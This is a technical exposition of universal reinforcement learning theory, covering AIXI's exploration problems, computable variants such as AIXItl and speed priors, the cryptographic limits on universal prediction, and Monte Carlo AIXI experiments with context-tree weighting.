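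An agent that goes left with probability p loses 1 − p per step on average in the environment that rewards going left, and p per step in the one that rewards going right. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more, so over T steps any policy has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two environments. The agent cannot avoid this by learning, because it has to choose before it receives its first percept.

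If the environment that rewards going left has a 10-bit program and the other has a 13-bit program, AIXI goes left. According to its prior, it is right with probability 8/9, but if it is wrong, the mistake is irreversible and it earns nothing forever. A predictor in a 13-bit world, by contrast, has a total error of at most about 9, whatever its other hypotheses are.

### Adding exploration

Since no agent can avoid every trap, researchers have settled for weaker goals. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best attainable from the same history shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions compare policies from the present history onwards, so reward the agent has already lost does not count. As Leike and Hutter point out, an agent can meet the weaker condition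 by entering a trap, since no policy could do better from there.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys the main fixes to AIXI. Each fix keeps a Bayesian mixture over environments but changes how the agent uses it to choose actions.

Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities and follows the best policy for that environment. It draws again after one effective horizon, the number of steps that account for nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cut-off of 1 per cent, the effective horizon is 459 steps. An agent with w = 0.9 on the dogmatic hypothesis draws a different one about once in ten draws. It may then deviate and find either that the threat was false, which frees the agent from it, or that it was true, in which case the agent has lost all its future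 reward.

Knowledge-seeking agents drop the external reward and maximise what they expect to learn. One version measures learning by the reduction in the entropy of the agent's probabilities over environments, where entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits. With odds of 8 to 1 between the two programs in the button example, the entropy is about 0.5 bits. Pressing right removes all of it and pressing left removes none, so this agent presses right even at its last step. Two other versions, Square and Shannon, seek percepts to which the mixture assigns low probability. This works in deterministic environments, but a source of random noise can attract these agents forever, because it keeps producing improbable percepts from which they learn nothing.

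BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, normally acts as AIXI would. When the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it instead acts as a knowledge-seeking agent for one effective horizon. BayesExp and Thompson sampling are both weakly asymptotically optimal for any reference machine. But Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

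*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents an agent that does not model its environment. The agent keeps a mixture over ways of predicting its own reward during the next H steps, and updates the mixture on the rewards that followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it takes a random action instead. The randomness matters because Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can always end up within ε of the best attainable value when ε is below 1/4. Kim and Lee show that their agent can get within any chosen ε of that value.

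The proof assumes that the mixture includes the true distribution of the agent's rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the mixture. The proof meets the condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The result suggests that an agent can act well in the long run without an explicit planner, but it does not make exploration safe. If an irreversible action is available at every step, an agent that keeps choosing at random will eventually take it.

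### The MDL agent

The MDL agent keeps only one hypothesis, the simplest environment consistent with its history. It acts optimally for that environment until the history rules it out. As in prediction, keeping one hypothesis saves computation.

But the MDL agent has no reason to explore. In the button example, it adopts the 10-bit program and presses left. The program's prediction comes true every time, so the agent never tries the right button, however many steps remain. AIXI tries it if more than eight steps remain. Aslanides and colleagues state that the MDL agent's hypothesis converges to the true environment if its hypothesis class contains that environment, but this can hold only if the agent's actions produce evidence that distinguishes the candidates.

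Randomness causes another problem, which Aslanides describes. The strict version of the agent drops a hypothesis only when its probability reaches exactly zero. The hypothesis that a machine pays out half the time gives every record of payments a positive probability, so the agent can never reject it, even if the machine pays out three times in four. The remedy is to return to the two-part code, which also penalizes a hypothesis for percepts to which it assigned low probability.

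### Experiments in small mazes

Until 2017, researchers had studied these variants of AIXI only through proofs about their long-run behaviour. Aslanides and colleagues tested them in grid mazes, usually ten squares by ten. At each step, the agent saw only which of the four neighbouring squares were walls. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty square and 10 for hitting a wall. One square contained an invisible dispenser, which usually paid 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent there. The planner looked six steps ahead and sampled 600 futures for each decision, and the team averaged the results over 50 runs.

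Even these mazes allowed too many hypotheses to list, since a six-by-six grid with two kinds of square has about 70 billion possible layouts. The team therefore used two restricted models. In one, the agent knows the layout and is uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which leaves at most 100 hypotheses. In the other, it is uncertain about each square separately.

The Bayesian agent, a stand-in for AIXI with equal weights on its hypotheses, earned significantly more with the broader model because it had more to learn and so explored more of the maze. With either model, it practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, it settled at a poor dispenser and never found a better one. No one had constructed its prior to mislead it, which suggests that too little exploration is also a problem with ordinary priors.

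Thompson sampling usually did worse than the Bayesian agent, despite its better long-run guarantee. Each hypothesis it drew put the dispenser on one particular square, so the agent walked there and waited. If the square was more than six steps away, the reward was beyond the planner's horizon and the agent did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when each agent had 100 milliseconds per decision instead of a fixed number of samples, because planning for one environment is faster.

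The agent that seeks reductions in entropy explored more than 90 per cent of one maze in 440 steps and ignored the dispenser it found on the way. The Square and Shannon agents tended to stay at the dispenser, because its random rewards were the only remaining source of surprise.

The MDL agent clearly outperformed the Bayesian agent in mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward. This is weak evidence for Occam's razor, because the hypotheses differed only in the location of the dispenser and their programs were almost the same length. The team ranked them by their position in a list instead. The list began near the agent's starting point, so the MDL agent searched nearby squares first, while the Bayesian agent often went deep into the maze before it had checked them. The experiment therefore shows that a good search order helps, but not that program length provides one. The short planning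 horizon also makes it hard to tell weaknesses of the agents from weaknesses of the planner, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

AIXI is not computable for any choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove this with an argument similar to Putnam's. If AIXI were computable, an environment could contain a simulation of it. Suppose this environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the simulation does, and a reward of 1 forever after the agent first acts differently. The environment would be computable, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w. While AIXI follows its own policy, it gets no reward, and by on-policy convergence its expected reward falls towards zero. Once this is below w, acting differently has a higher expected reward, because with probability at least w it gives a reward of 1 forever. AIXI's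 policy would then not maximise expected reward, which contradicts its definition.

AIXI is uncomputable because it uses a mixture over all programs, which is uncomputable for the same reason as K. Planning alone would not make it uncomputable, since an agent that knows a computable environment can in principle compute a policy within any chosen ε of the optimum, although the search may be hopeless in practice, as with perfect chess.

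Exact optimality is also difficult because two actions may have the same value. A computation that keeps revising its estimates can find out which of two different values is larger, but it can never confirm that two values are equal, so its preferred action may switch back and forth forever. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this because it can stop comparing once its estimates are accurate enough.

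The agent's choices and computability also depend on how value is defined. Some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts at some point, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Leike and Hutter give the example of a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and one that gives a tiny reward once and then nothing forever. Under the original definition, the agent prefers the tiny reward. If the definition counts every reward received, the agent prefers the reward of 1 and is also easier to compute. The table gives their results for discounted rewards without a fixed lifetime. "One level above limit-computable" means limit-computable given a device that solves the halting problem.

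| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, every reward counts | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, only endless futures count | At most two levels above; not limit-computable for some machines | At most one level above; not limit-computable for some machines |

The 2015 paper leaves open whether the true level for exact AIXI, with every reward counted, is lower than the one in the table. Adding exploration need not make an agent less computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that knowledge-seeking agents with a finite horizon also have limit-computable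 policies within ε of the optimum.

Near-optimal AIXI is therefore limit-computable, which is the minimum Leike and Hutter require. But an agent may have to act before the program's provisional choice is good enough. Hutter addressed this problem with AIXItl, a variant that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

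## Charging hypotheses for running time

AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Leonid Levin and Jürgen Schmidhuber instead give a slow hypothesis some weight, but less than a fast one of the same length.

### AIXItl

Hutter rejects the obvious way to bound AIXI, which is to keep only the environment programs within the two limits and plan as before, because the planner would still have to search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With two possible actions and two possible percepts, twenty steps give about a trillion futures. The agent would outplay any chess program that searches exhaustively within the time limit, but Hutter notes that such programs play very poorly.

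AIXItl therefore searches over policies. Each candidate policy outputs, along with each action, an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on, which Hutter calls its claim.

1. It writes out every string of a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs, in a fixed logical system, that some policy never overrates itself. A policy overrates itself if it ever claims more than its expected reward under AIXI's universal mixture.
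2. It discards the policies that are longer than l bits.
3. It gives the history to every remaining policy and runs each for t steps. If a policy produces no output in time, its claim counts as 0.
4. It takes the action of the policy with the highest claim.
5. It receives the next percept and returns to step 3.

Without the proofs, a policy could win every vote by claiming the maximum reward. A policy cannot compute its expected reward exactly, because the mixture is uncomputable, but it can compute a lower bound, for example by running environment programs for a limited time and counting only the rewards found so far. Further computation can only add to that total, so the bound never exceeds the true value and can get arbitrarily close to it with enough time.

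Hutter proves that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a proof of the chosen length. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, had already given the computation time of an early version as about t × 2^l. For l = 100, there are about 10^30 candidate policies. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40,000 years for one decision if each policy ran for a single step, and 40 million years if each ran for 1,000 steps. A hundred bits is also very little room for a policy, equivalent to about twelve characters of text.

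The search for proofs takes even longer, because a proof about a policy is usually much longer than the policy. For proofs of 1,000 bits, the search takes about 10^307 steps before the agent can act.

The guarantee also does not cover a policy that acts well but has no short proof of its claims. AIXItl can switch policies at any step, and Hutter points out that it is usually hard to take over another player's chess game halfway through. The policies' claims refer to AIXI's mixture, so AIXItl depends on the reference machine, as AIXI does.

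AIXItl's program is short because it contains only a fixed part and the three limits. Its description length therefore doesn't indicate how much computation it takes to run.

### Levin's complexity and Levin search

Levin's complexity, Kt, adds running time to description length on a logarithmic scale:

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)),

where the minimum runs over all programs p that output x, |p| is the length of p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length.

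Adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to a program's length can change which program is preferred. Suppose one program outputs x with 100 bits and 2^60 steps, and another with 130 bits and 2^20 steps. The first is better by 30 bits on length alone, but the second is better by 10 when running time is included (150 against 160). At a billion steps per second, the first program takes about 37 years and the second about a millisecond.

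The rule of adding one bit for each doubling of running time comes from a search method now known as Levin search. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a version that proceeds in phases. Phase i runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program finishes in phase i if its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most i. The 130-bit program gets the 2^20 steps it needs in phase 150. The 100-bit program gets only 2^50 steps in that phase and doesn't finish until phase 160, when it gets the 2^60 steps it needs.

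Kt is computable, although K is not. Once the search has found a program with a score of 150, no program that runs for more than 2^150 steps can beat it, so the search never has to wait for a program that may not halt.

Levin search can also solve any problem whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every possible program at once and stops when one produces a correct answer. If the best program is p, the search is slower than p by a factor of at least 2^|p|. This factor barely grows with the size of the problem, but for a 130-bit program it is about 10^39. AIXItl has the same defect, because it also finds a good program by trying all the others.

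### Speed priors

A prior can charge for time in the same way. Filan and colleagues define one that follows Kt directly:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the same programs as in Solomonoff's M. Each program has its usual weight divided by its running time. Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002, S_Fast, instead adds up weights over the phases of Levin search. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives each program the weight 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x), so it charges for every bit of length twice. For the two programs above, this restores the original order.

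| Prior | 100 bits, 2^60 steps | 130 bits, 2^20 steps | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | 2^(−100) | 2^(−130) | The shorter program |
| S_Kt | 2^(−160) | 2^(−150) | The faster program |
| S_Fast | 2^(−260) | 2^(−280) | The shorter program |

Under S_Kt, the strings that no program can output within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t, and a similar limit holds for S_Fast. These limits are an assumption about the world as well as a way to save computation. Hutter's examples of environments that may be hard to calculate are a strong opponent in a game and the chemistry of biological molecules. A speed prior gives such environments less weight even if one of them is the true environment.

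The proof of M's error bound carries over to S_Kt with one change. If a program p generates the sequence and takes t(n) steps for the first n bits, its weight is never below 2^(−|p|)/t(n). The total error over n bits is therefore at most

|p| ln 2 + ln t(n).

For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, this bound is about 97 over the first million bits, compared with 69 for M. Unlike M's bound, it keeps growing with the number of bits, but only logarithmically.

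S_Kt also predicts random data well if a program can estimate the true distribution to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss over n steps of a predictor that knows the distribution. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt's expected loss exceeds L by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows no faster than log n. For coin flips, half of all guesses are wrong, so L is proportional to n and the excess grows no faster than √(n log n). The constants depend on the distribution and can be large.

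Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for S_Fast only when the sequence is deterministic. A program that outputs n specific coin flips must contain about n bits, and S_Fast penalizes each of those bits twice. The same method of proof then gives a bound proportional to n, which guarantees nothing. They suspect that the better guarantee actually fails for S_Fast.

The next table gives their results on the time it takes to compute each prior to within a fixed percentage.

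| Prior | Any string of n bits | Predicting a sequence that has a polynomial-time program |
|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | Exponential time is enough, polynomial time is not | Polynomial time |
| S_Kt | Doubly exponential time is enough, polynomial time is not | Exponential time |

Both algorithms run phases of Levin search and add up the weights they find until the remaining weight is negligible. After k phases, the remaining weight is at most 2^(−k) for S_Fast. For S_Kt the bound is 2/(k + 1), because long programs that run quickly can still have significant combined weight. Reducing the bound to one in a thousand or less takes 10 phases for S_Fast and 1,999 for S_Kt, and each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

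The polynomial running time for S_Fast also includes a very large constant factor. In the proof, the number of steps is proportional to 2^(2|p|), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program.

The proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate any of these priors adapts Putnam's argument. If such an algorithm existed, the sequence built to make it wrong at every step would also have a polynomial-time program. The error bound would then allow the algorithm only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence, which is a contradiction.

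### What a speed prior implies for curiosity

Schmidhuber has long proposed rewarding curious agents for compression progress, or finding shorter descriptions of their data. Such an agent has to predict which data it will be able to compress further with more computation. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) examined whether past progress can guide that prediction.

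As r increases, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data within r steps falls in sudden drops. Each drop represents a regularity that took more computation to find. Given the drops so far and a prior over data, one can calculate how much further the length should fall.

Under the universal prior, the chance of another drop depends mainly on how recent the last one was, and roughly halves with each bit of delay. These bits measure time on an extreme scale, where k bits stand for the longest time that any halting k-bit program can run. If 100 bits are still open to compression, the universal prior predicts about 2,500 times as much progress as a prior that depends only on the length of the data.

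Under the speed prior, expected progress is close to zero because the programs that would produce the next drop run for so long that dividing by their running time leaves them almost no weight. A curious agent with this prior would treat its best description so far as final and stop looking.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber caution that this result is partly an artefact of the time scale, which grows faster than any computable function. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each, including about 2.3 billion programs in the minimal language Brainfuck. Expected progress again fell as the last drop receded, but the speed prior reduced it less than the theory predicts. This is unsurprising, since a program can lose at most about 17 bits of weight for running 100,000 steps. A speed prior therefore discourages curiosity about regularities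 that take enormous computations to find, but has a much milder effect when computation is limited to realistic amounts.

### The cryptographic barrier

The sequence that an approximation of a speed prior fails to predict takes longer to generate than the approximation takes to make its predictions. This does not rule out a successful predictor that has much more computing time than its environment. But if standard cryptographic assumptions are correct, a polynomial increase in computing time is not enough.

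A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a randomly chosen input, any efficient algorithm that sees only the output almost always fails to find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

Hutter uses RSA, an encryption scheme whose public key is the product of two primes, to illustrate the problem. "Factor the key, then decrypt" is a short rule, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, but all known ways of factoring a large key take far too long. AIXItl could in theory factor the key during its setup, though no practical setup time would be enough.

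The same difficulty arises in prediction. Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Suppose such a generator and its seed take 1,000 bits together, and producing n bits takes n² steps. Over a million bits, S_Kt's total error is at most about 721. An efficient predictor can do hardly better than chance, so its total error is about 500,000. The data contain enough information to identify the seed, but finding it takes too much computation.

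In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that this connection is exact. One-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it within a fixed polynomial number of steps. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial q, every efficient algorithm gives the wrong value for at least one in q(n) of the n-bit strings.

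Russell Impagliazzo and Levin had considered the opposite case in 1990. If one-way functions do not exist, universal extrapolation is feasible on average. An efficient algorithm can then approximate the predictions of a time-bounded universal prior on most data from any source that an efficient program can simulate. In 2023, Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima used this result to construct general learning algorithms that need no prior knowledge of the source, but that also work only if one-way functions do not exist.

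If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict about as well as a time-bounded universal prior on every source that an efficient program can simulate. An agent therefore cannot be both that general and computationally tractable, even in worlds that take little compute to simulate.

Despite this barrier, a predictor can still do well on a particular source or a narrower class. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vladimir Vovk, who fixed a polynomial time limit in advance and considered sources whose description length grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. One polynomial-time predictor succeeds on all of them. The number of unknown bits matters because twenty leave about a million candidates, which a computer can try one by one, while 256 leave about 10^77. Monte Carlo AIXI avoids the barrier by restricting its hypotheses to a narrow language,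 and any "frugal universal prior", which would have to be both rich and tractable, must also exclude some sources of this kind.

### Depth, grasp and stored results

Kt and the speed priors combine length and running time in a single score. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) keeps them separate and asks what a system can achieve with a given amount of outside information and a given number of computational steps.

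The computational depth of an output is the least work it takes to produce it from a description close to the shortest possible. Charles Bennett introduced the idea as logical depth. A table of perfect play for chess endgames with few pieces is deep, because the rules of the game determine every entry but filling in the table takes enormous computation. A random string is shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and just prints it. Work-bounded complexity is the length of the shortest input that produces the output within a given amount of work.

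Sunehag's example is a search for the one string of n bits that a test accepts, with a hint that gives the first few bits. For n = 40, trying every string without a hint can take about a trillion tests. A 20-bit hint reduces this to about a million, and a system that can run only 1,000 tests needs a 31-bit hint. Each bit of the hint halves the work, and Kt likewise treats one bit of program length as equivalent to a factor of two in running time. This applies only to exhaustive search, and a better method might need far fewer tests.

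Sunehag defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach at each work budget, given a fixed amount of outside information. A chess expert who sees the right move at once has a better grasp of the position than a novice who finds the same move only after long calculation, which Sunehag calls grind. The same distinction applies to systems that guess repeatedly. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds in two out of five needs 5.

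Earlier work can make a deep task quick to complete. A chess engine with an endgame table in memory, for example, can look up a result it would otherwise have to calculate. Sunehag measures the table's contribution by comparing the engine with and without it, keeping everything else the same, including the hints the engine receives.

A short method can save as much work as a large table. In one example, each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, and at every step each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps the remainder after division by 2. Directly simulating 1,024 steps to find one cell's value takes 524,800 updates. But 1,024 is a power of two, and after any such number of steps all but two of the starting values cancel. The answer is the sum, modulo 2, of the cell's own starting value and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. A program that uses this rule only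 has to scan along the row and add two bits.

The time needed to use a hypothesis therefore depends on what the agent has already computed. In the earlier example, the 100-bit program ranked below the 130-bit program because it took 2^60 steps to run. Once an agent has run the 100-bit program and stored the output, using the result takes only a few steps, and the shorter program is preferable again. A speed prior that counts every step as if nothing had been computed still divides that program's weight by 2^60.

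Somebody has to do the work first, and Sunehag measures it separately as acquisition depth. If a table takes 10^12 steps to build and saves 10^9 steps per use, it saves as many steps as it took to build after 1,000 uses, ignoring storage. Whether to build it depends on the tasks the agent expects to face.

Sunehag also gives a procedure for finding useful routines. It tries every candidate routine on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that minimises total work plus a fixed charge for each bit of its length, which is a form of Occam's razor for methods. It alternates the routine's steps with those of an exhaustive search so that every trial ends. If the exhaustive search alone takes 10,000 steps on the training tasks and the charge is 100 steps per bit, no routine longer than 100 bits can be chosen. That still leaves about 2^101 candidates, so the procedure is as impractical as AIXItl's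 search. A routine that saves work on the training tasks also may not save any on later ones.

Sunehag points out that AIXI's definition leaves out the work saved by computing something once and reusing it. He describes agents that can do only limited work, have limited memory, and must choose what to compute and what to keep. His framework allows such agents to be compared, but it provides neither a prior for them nor a bound on their errors. Depth is also hard to measure, because its definition refers to the shortest description of the output, whose length is uncomputable in general. Even when the limit on the input's length is known, a successful run gives only an upper bound on the least work required. A lower bound requires a proof that no run using less work would succeed.

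## Restricting the hypothesis language

AIXItl and the speed priors keep general programs as hypotheses and limit how long they run. An agent can instead use a narrower language that lets it compute the average over all hypotheses exactly and quickly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced programs with trees that predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The paper's agent kept AIXI's two parts, a planner and a mixture weighted by description length, and ran on an ordinary workstation.

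### From counting bits to context trees

The trees rely on a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias, which Krichevsky and Trofimov published in 1981. After a zeros and b ones, the KT estimator gives the next bit a probability of

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

of being a 1. This is 1/2 before any data, 3/4 after a single 1, and 1/10 after four zeros. The estimator is itself a mixture, which averages over all possible biases with somewhat more prior weight near 0 and 1. Multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability of a whole string, which depends only on how many zeros and ones the string contains.

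The estimator does badly on 01010101. Because the string has four zeros and four ones, the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.00107, compared with 0.0039 for a fair coin. It does better with separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. If the bit before the string was a 1, every bit that follows a 1 is a 0, and every bit that follows a 0 is a 1. Each set of counts then covers four identical bits, which have a probability of ½ × ¾ × ⅚ × ⅞, or about 0.273. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.0748, so the string takes 3.7 bits with this context and 9.9 without it.

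A prediction suffix tree extends this idea. The lookup starts at the last bit and, depending on its value, either stops or moves to the bit before it, and so on up to a maximum depth D. Each stopping point is a leaf with its own counts. Veness and colleagues encode the shape of a tree by writing a 1 for every node that branches and a 0 for every leaf, except leaves at depth D, which need no code because they cannot branch. A tree with a code of l bits gets the prior weight 2^(−l), and these weights add up to 1.

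When D is 1, there are two possible trees, the one without context and the one that looks at the last bit. Each has a one-bit code and so a weight of 1/2. The mixture gives 01010101 a probability of

½ × 0.00107 + ½ × 0.0748 = 0.0379.

Nearly all of this comes from the tree with context, which now has about 99 per cent of the probability. That tree assigns probability 0.9 to another 0 and the other tree assigns it 0.5, so the mixture assigns it 0.89.

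### Averaging over all the trees at once

There are 5 binary context trees of depth at most 2 and 26 of depth at most 3. Each further level roughly squares the number, giving 458,330 trees for a maximum depth of 5 and about 10^181 for a maximum depth of 10. Context-tree weighting, which Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens introduced in 1995, computes the exact mixture over all of these trees without listing them.

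It keeps one full tree of depth D with counts at every node, including the nodes in the middle. Let KT(n) be the probability that the estimator gives to the bits that arrived at node n. At the deepest level, the weighted probability P(n) equals KT(n). Everywhere else

P(n) = ½ KT(n) + ½ P(n0) × P(n1),

where n0 and n1 are the two nodes below n. The first term represents stopping at n, and the second represents looking one bit further back. Multiplying out the formula at the root for D = 2 gives one term with weight 1/2, for the tree that never branches, and four terms with weight 1/8, for the other four trees. These are exactly the weights from the code, and the same holds at any depth.

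A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root to the bottom, so an update at depth D changes D + 1 nodes. At a depth of 96 this is 97 nodes, although the number of trees in the average is far too large to write out in digits. So few changes are enough because trees that stop at the same node use the same counts there, and the algorithm calculates that node's factor once for all of them. General programs share no such structure, so AIXItl has to try them one at a time.

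Suppose n bits of data come from a tree with L leaves and fixed probabilities. Compared with a predictor given the tree and its probabilities from the start, context-tree weighting needs at most the length of the tree's code plus about L × (½ log₂(n/L) + 1) extra bits. For a million bits of data, that is at most 112 extra bits with 10 leaves and about 8,000 with 1,000 leaves, because the method must estimate each leaf's probability separately.

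### Monte Carlo AIXI

Veness and colleagues made two changes to turn this predictor into a model of an environment. They included the agent's actions in the history without predicting them, since the agent chooses them. They also used a separate tree for each bit of the percept, so the third bit of an observation, for example, has its own statistics and can depend on the first two.

The planner samples possible futures instead of searching exhaustively as AIXI does, which is why the name includes "Monte Carlo".

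1. Starting from the present, it repeatedly picks the action with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. After each action it draws a percept from the mixture, and it updates the trees as if the percept had really arrived.
2. When it reaches a history it has not sampled before, it picks actions at random up to the horizon.
3. It adds the total reward to the averages for every history along the way, and restores the trees to their earlier state.

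With enough samples, the averages converge to the values that a full search would give. Because the trees learn from imagined percepts, the planner can in principle give up reward now to gain useful information, as AIXI does. In practice it searched only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is often too few for the benefits of exploration to appear. Veness and colleagues therefore also made the agent act at random, nearly all the time at first and gradually less often.

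They tested it on eight small problems. In the corridor, the agent moves between four identical-looking cells in a row, one of which gives a reward. In the tiger problem, it must open one of two doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and a penalty of 100 behind the other. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives a report that is right 85 per cent of the time. Opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5 after one report and about 6.7 after two reports that agree. In the extended version, the safe door gives a reward of 30, but the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. In the biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

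The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed to play almost optimally, and its average reward over 5,000 further steps without random actions. The last column shows the reward with a simpler planner, which compares only the first actions and continues each at random.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Futures sampled per decision | Reward per step | With simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
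| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these rewards are easy to check. In the tiger problem, a player who opens a door once the reports favor it by two earns about 1.08 per step in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can earn 0.25 per round by throwing scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then throwing paper. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible result is 1/18 per round.

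The agent did as well as or better than two earlier algorithms on these problems. The full planner made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where the agent must take several steps in the right order. Veness and colleagues conclude that on most of their tests an accurate model mattered more than planning.

Learning that model took the agent 5,000 steps of experience in a four-cell corridor and five million in a three-card game. The leaves of a tree share no statistics, so the agent has to learn about the same threat separately in two corners of a noughts-and-crosses board. The prior helps at the beginning by giving most of its weight to small trees, which need less data, but the agent still cannot apply what it learns at one leaf to another.

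A larger test used a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states. The agent could see only the walls, food and ghosts in its direct line of sight, and could smell nearby food. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts when it could eat them. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. One likely reason is that its 96-bit context covered fewer than four steps of the game, at 26 bits per step.

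Veness and colleagues also argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible in the long run if the next percept depends only on a fixed number of recent steps, the probabilities never change, and the agent can recover from every mistake. The last condition excludes traps, a problem that no policy can solve in general. The researchers admit that their argument is not completely rigorous.

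These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. As late as 2017, Aslanides and colleagues described them as the only non-trivial experiments with AIXI apart from their own, which used the same planner. Later researchers mostly tried to widen the hypothesis language while keeping the average over hypotheses fast to compute.

### Using description length to choose states

Context trees search for patterns in every recent bit, whether or not it matters for the agent's reward. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) proposed that the agent first decide what to remember, using a map Φ that assigns each history to one of a limited number of states. The agent then treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Standard methods find the best policy for such a process in polynomial time. In chess against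 an opponent who never changes strategy, the position on the board is a sufficient state. For moving objects in classical physics, the locations at two successive moments are enough.

The agent chooses the map with the lowest cost:

Cost(Φ) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(Φ),

where CL is the length of a code in bits. To encode n symbols from an alphabet of m, Hutter uses n times their entropy plus ½(m − 1) log₂ n bits for the frequencies of the symbols. The second part is this short because n observations determine a frequency only to an accuracy of about 1/√n. There is one such sequence of next states for every combination of a state and an action, so every additional state adds frequencies to encode.

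A map with a single state makes the first term zero but leaves the rewards unexplained. A map with a new state for every history could explain any rewards, but its states never recur, so the agent learns nothing from them. Minimizing the cost is meant to select a map between these extremes.

Hutter's example is a world that produces a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, at every step. The reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The candidate maps remember the last k flips. The table gives the code lengths in bits after 1,000 steps, ignoring the small term for the map itself.

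| Flips remembered | States | Code for states | Code for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

Remembering two flips is correct and takes the fewest bits in total. Remembering one flip is worse than remembering nothing, because it saves about as many bits on the rewards as it adds for the states. Remembering three flips adds frequencies without making the rewards more predictable. With fewer than about 25 steps of data, remembering nothing would take the fewest bits.

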